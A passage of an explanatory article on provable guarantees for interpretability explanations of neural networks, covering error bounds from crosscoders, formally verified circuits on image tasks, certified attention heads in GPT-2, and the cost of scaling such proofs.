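The measure also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. In the last two rows of the table, a better way of adding ranges doubled the proved accuracy with about the same number of operations. A weak bound may therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that nobody has found a good way to use it. The number of operations also excludes the hours experts spend finding the explanation and writing the proof.

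*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies these handwritten proofs as the main obstacle to larger models and outlines a way to generate them automatically. It starts from a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features to describe activations in many layers. The error after each layer is at most

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten.

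For a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, this method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but has not yet given one for the whole model. The calculation does show where the explanation falls short. Much of the error came from several features affecting the same neuron at once, and a training penalty on such interactions helped. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the crosscoder had recovered, compared with 10 per cent without it.

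### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers normally test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead require it to stay close to the full model throughout a continuous region around each input. They join the model and the circuit into one network that feeds both the same input, then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount in that region. The program repeats this check each time they try removing a part from the circuit.

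On four image tasks, they compared this search with one that checks only sampled inputs. The table shows how many of the sampled circuits remained accurate throughout the region, and each method's average circuit size and computing time.

| Task | Sampled circuits that held | Parts, sampled / proved | Seconds, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
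| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

All the circuits from the new method held, as the method guarantees. They were only slightly larger, so the guarantee added little to what a person would have to read. But the method took thousands of times as much computing, up to 50 minutes per circuit, even on small networks.

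Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works for every value the omitted parts could take across a range of inputs. This addresses the usual problem of whether to replace those values with zeros or averages. Of the circuits found using zeros or averages, between 33 and 63 per cent passed this stricter test.

They also show that "minimal" can mean several things. Suppose three parts output a, b and b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, and the model combines them with XOR. The two copies of b cancel, so the result is a. Removing any one part can give a wrong result, so all three look necessary. But removing both copies of b leaves a circuit that still outputs a. To rule out a smaller circuit like this, a search has to consider removing several parts together, which takes more computation.

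*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the examples used to find it. This addresses the instability of circuit searches, not their accuracy.

Two projects have produced guarantees for models the size of GPT-2. In the first, Zhang and colleagues examined two attention heads that are both labeled as detecting a repeated name in the indirect object circuit. Under very small changes to the input, they could certify that the first head kept attending mainly to the same token on all 60 prompts, but they could certify this for the second head on only one prompt. These results concern the first layer, where the method gives strict proofs. The heads already differed on the unchanged prompts, however, with the first attending to the expected name on all 60 and the second on only 36.

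The second project, Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), verifies a circuit that chooses a single or double quote to close a quotation. The circuit has only three connections. On 1,280 listed prompts, Somani proved that it makes the right choice, that each connection is necessary for some prompts, and that small changes to the final activations don't alter the choice. Together, the checks took 67 seconds. But the proof applies to a modified model. Somani first removed a standard operation that rescales activations and replaced attention heads with short programs. On a similar task with brackets, where Somani didn't build the circuit this way, only a circuit with all 144 heads was exactly right on new prompts, so requiring perfect agreement can make an explanation too large to be useful.

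### Are guarantees for small models worth having?

For language models, the evidence largely supports the objection that these guarantees cover either models nobody needs explained or sets of inputs too narrow to matter. Computing time also rises steeply with model size. Zhang and colleagues needed about 22 seconds per sample to certify what a head attends to in the second layer of GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, which is less than three times as large, they needed about 45 minutes. They certified only 41 per cent of cases there, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91 per cent.

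Defenders of guarantees can reply that they provide a standard for judging faster methods. The image experiments show that circuits can pass a sampled test and fail just outside the sample. Researchers could use small models like these to learn which quick tests best predict whether a proof would succeed, then use those tests on larger models. But nobody has shown that the best tests for small image classifiers are also the best for language models, so doing well on small models would be a reason to prefer a test but wouldn't guarantee that it works on larger ones.

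Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. That might give useful bounds for larger models, but a user would have to accept some chance that the explanation is wrong.

Whether the loan applicant can get a guaranteed explanation depends largely on the model the bank uses. If the bank scores applications with a small network and a few dozen features, a verification program may well be able to prove that a low income was enough for the refusal. If the bank gives the whole application to a large language model, no current method can prove that a low income would be enough however the rest of the application was written.
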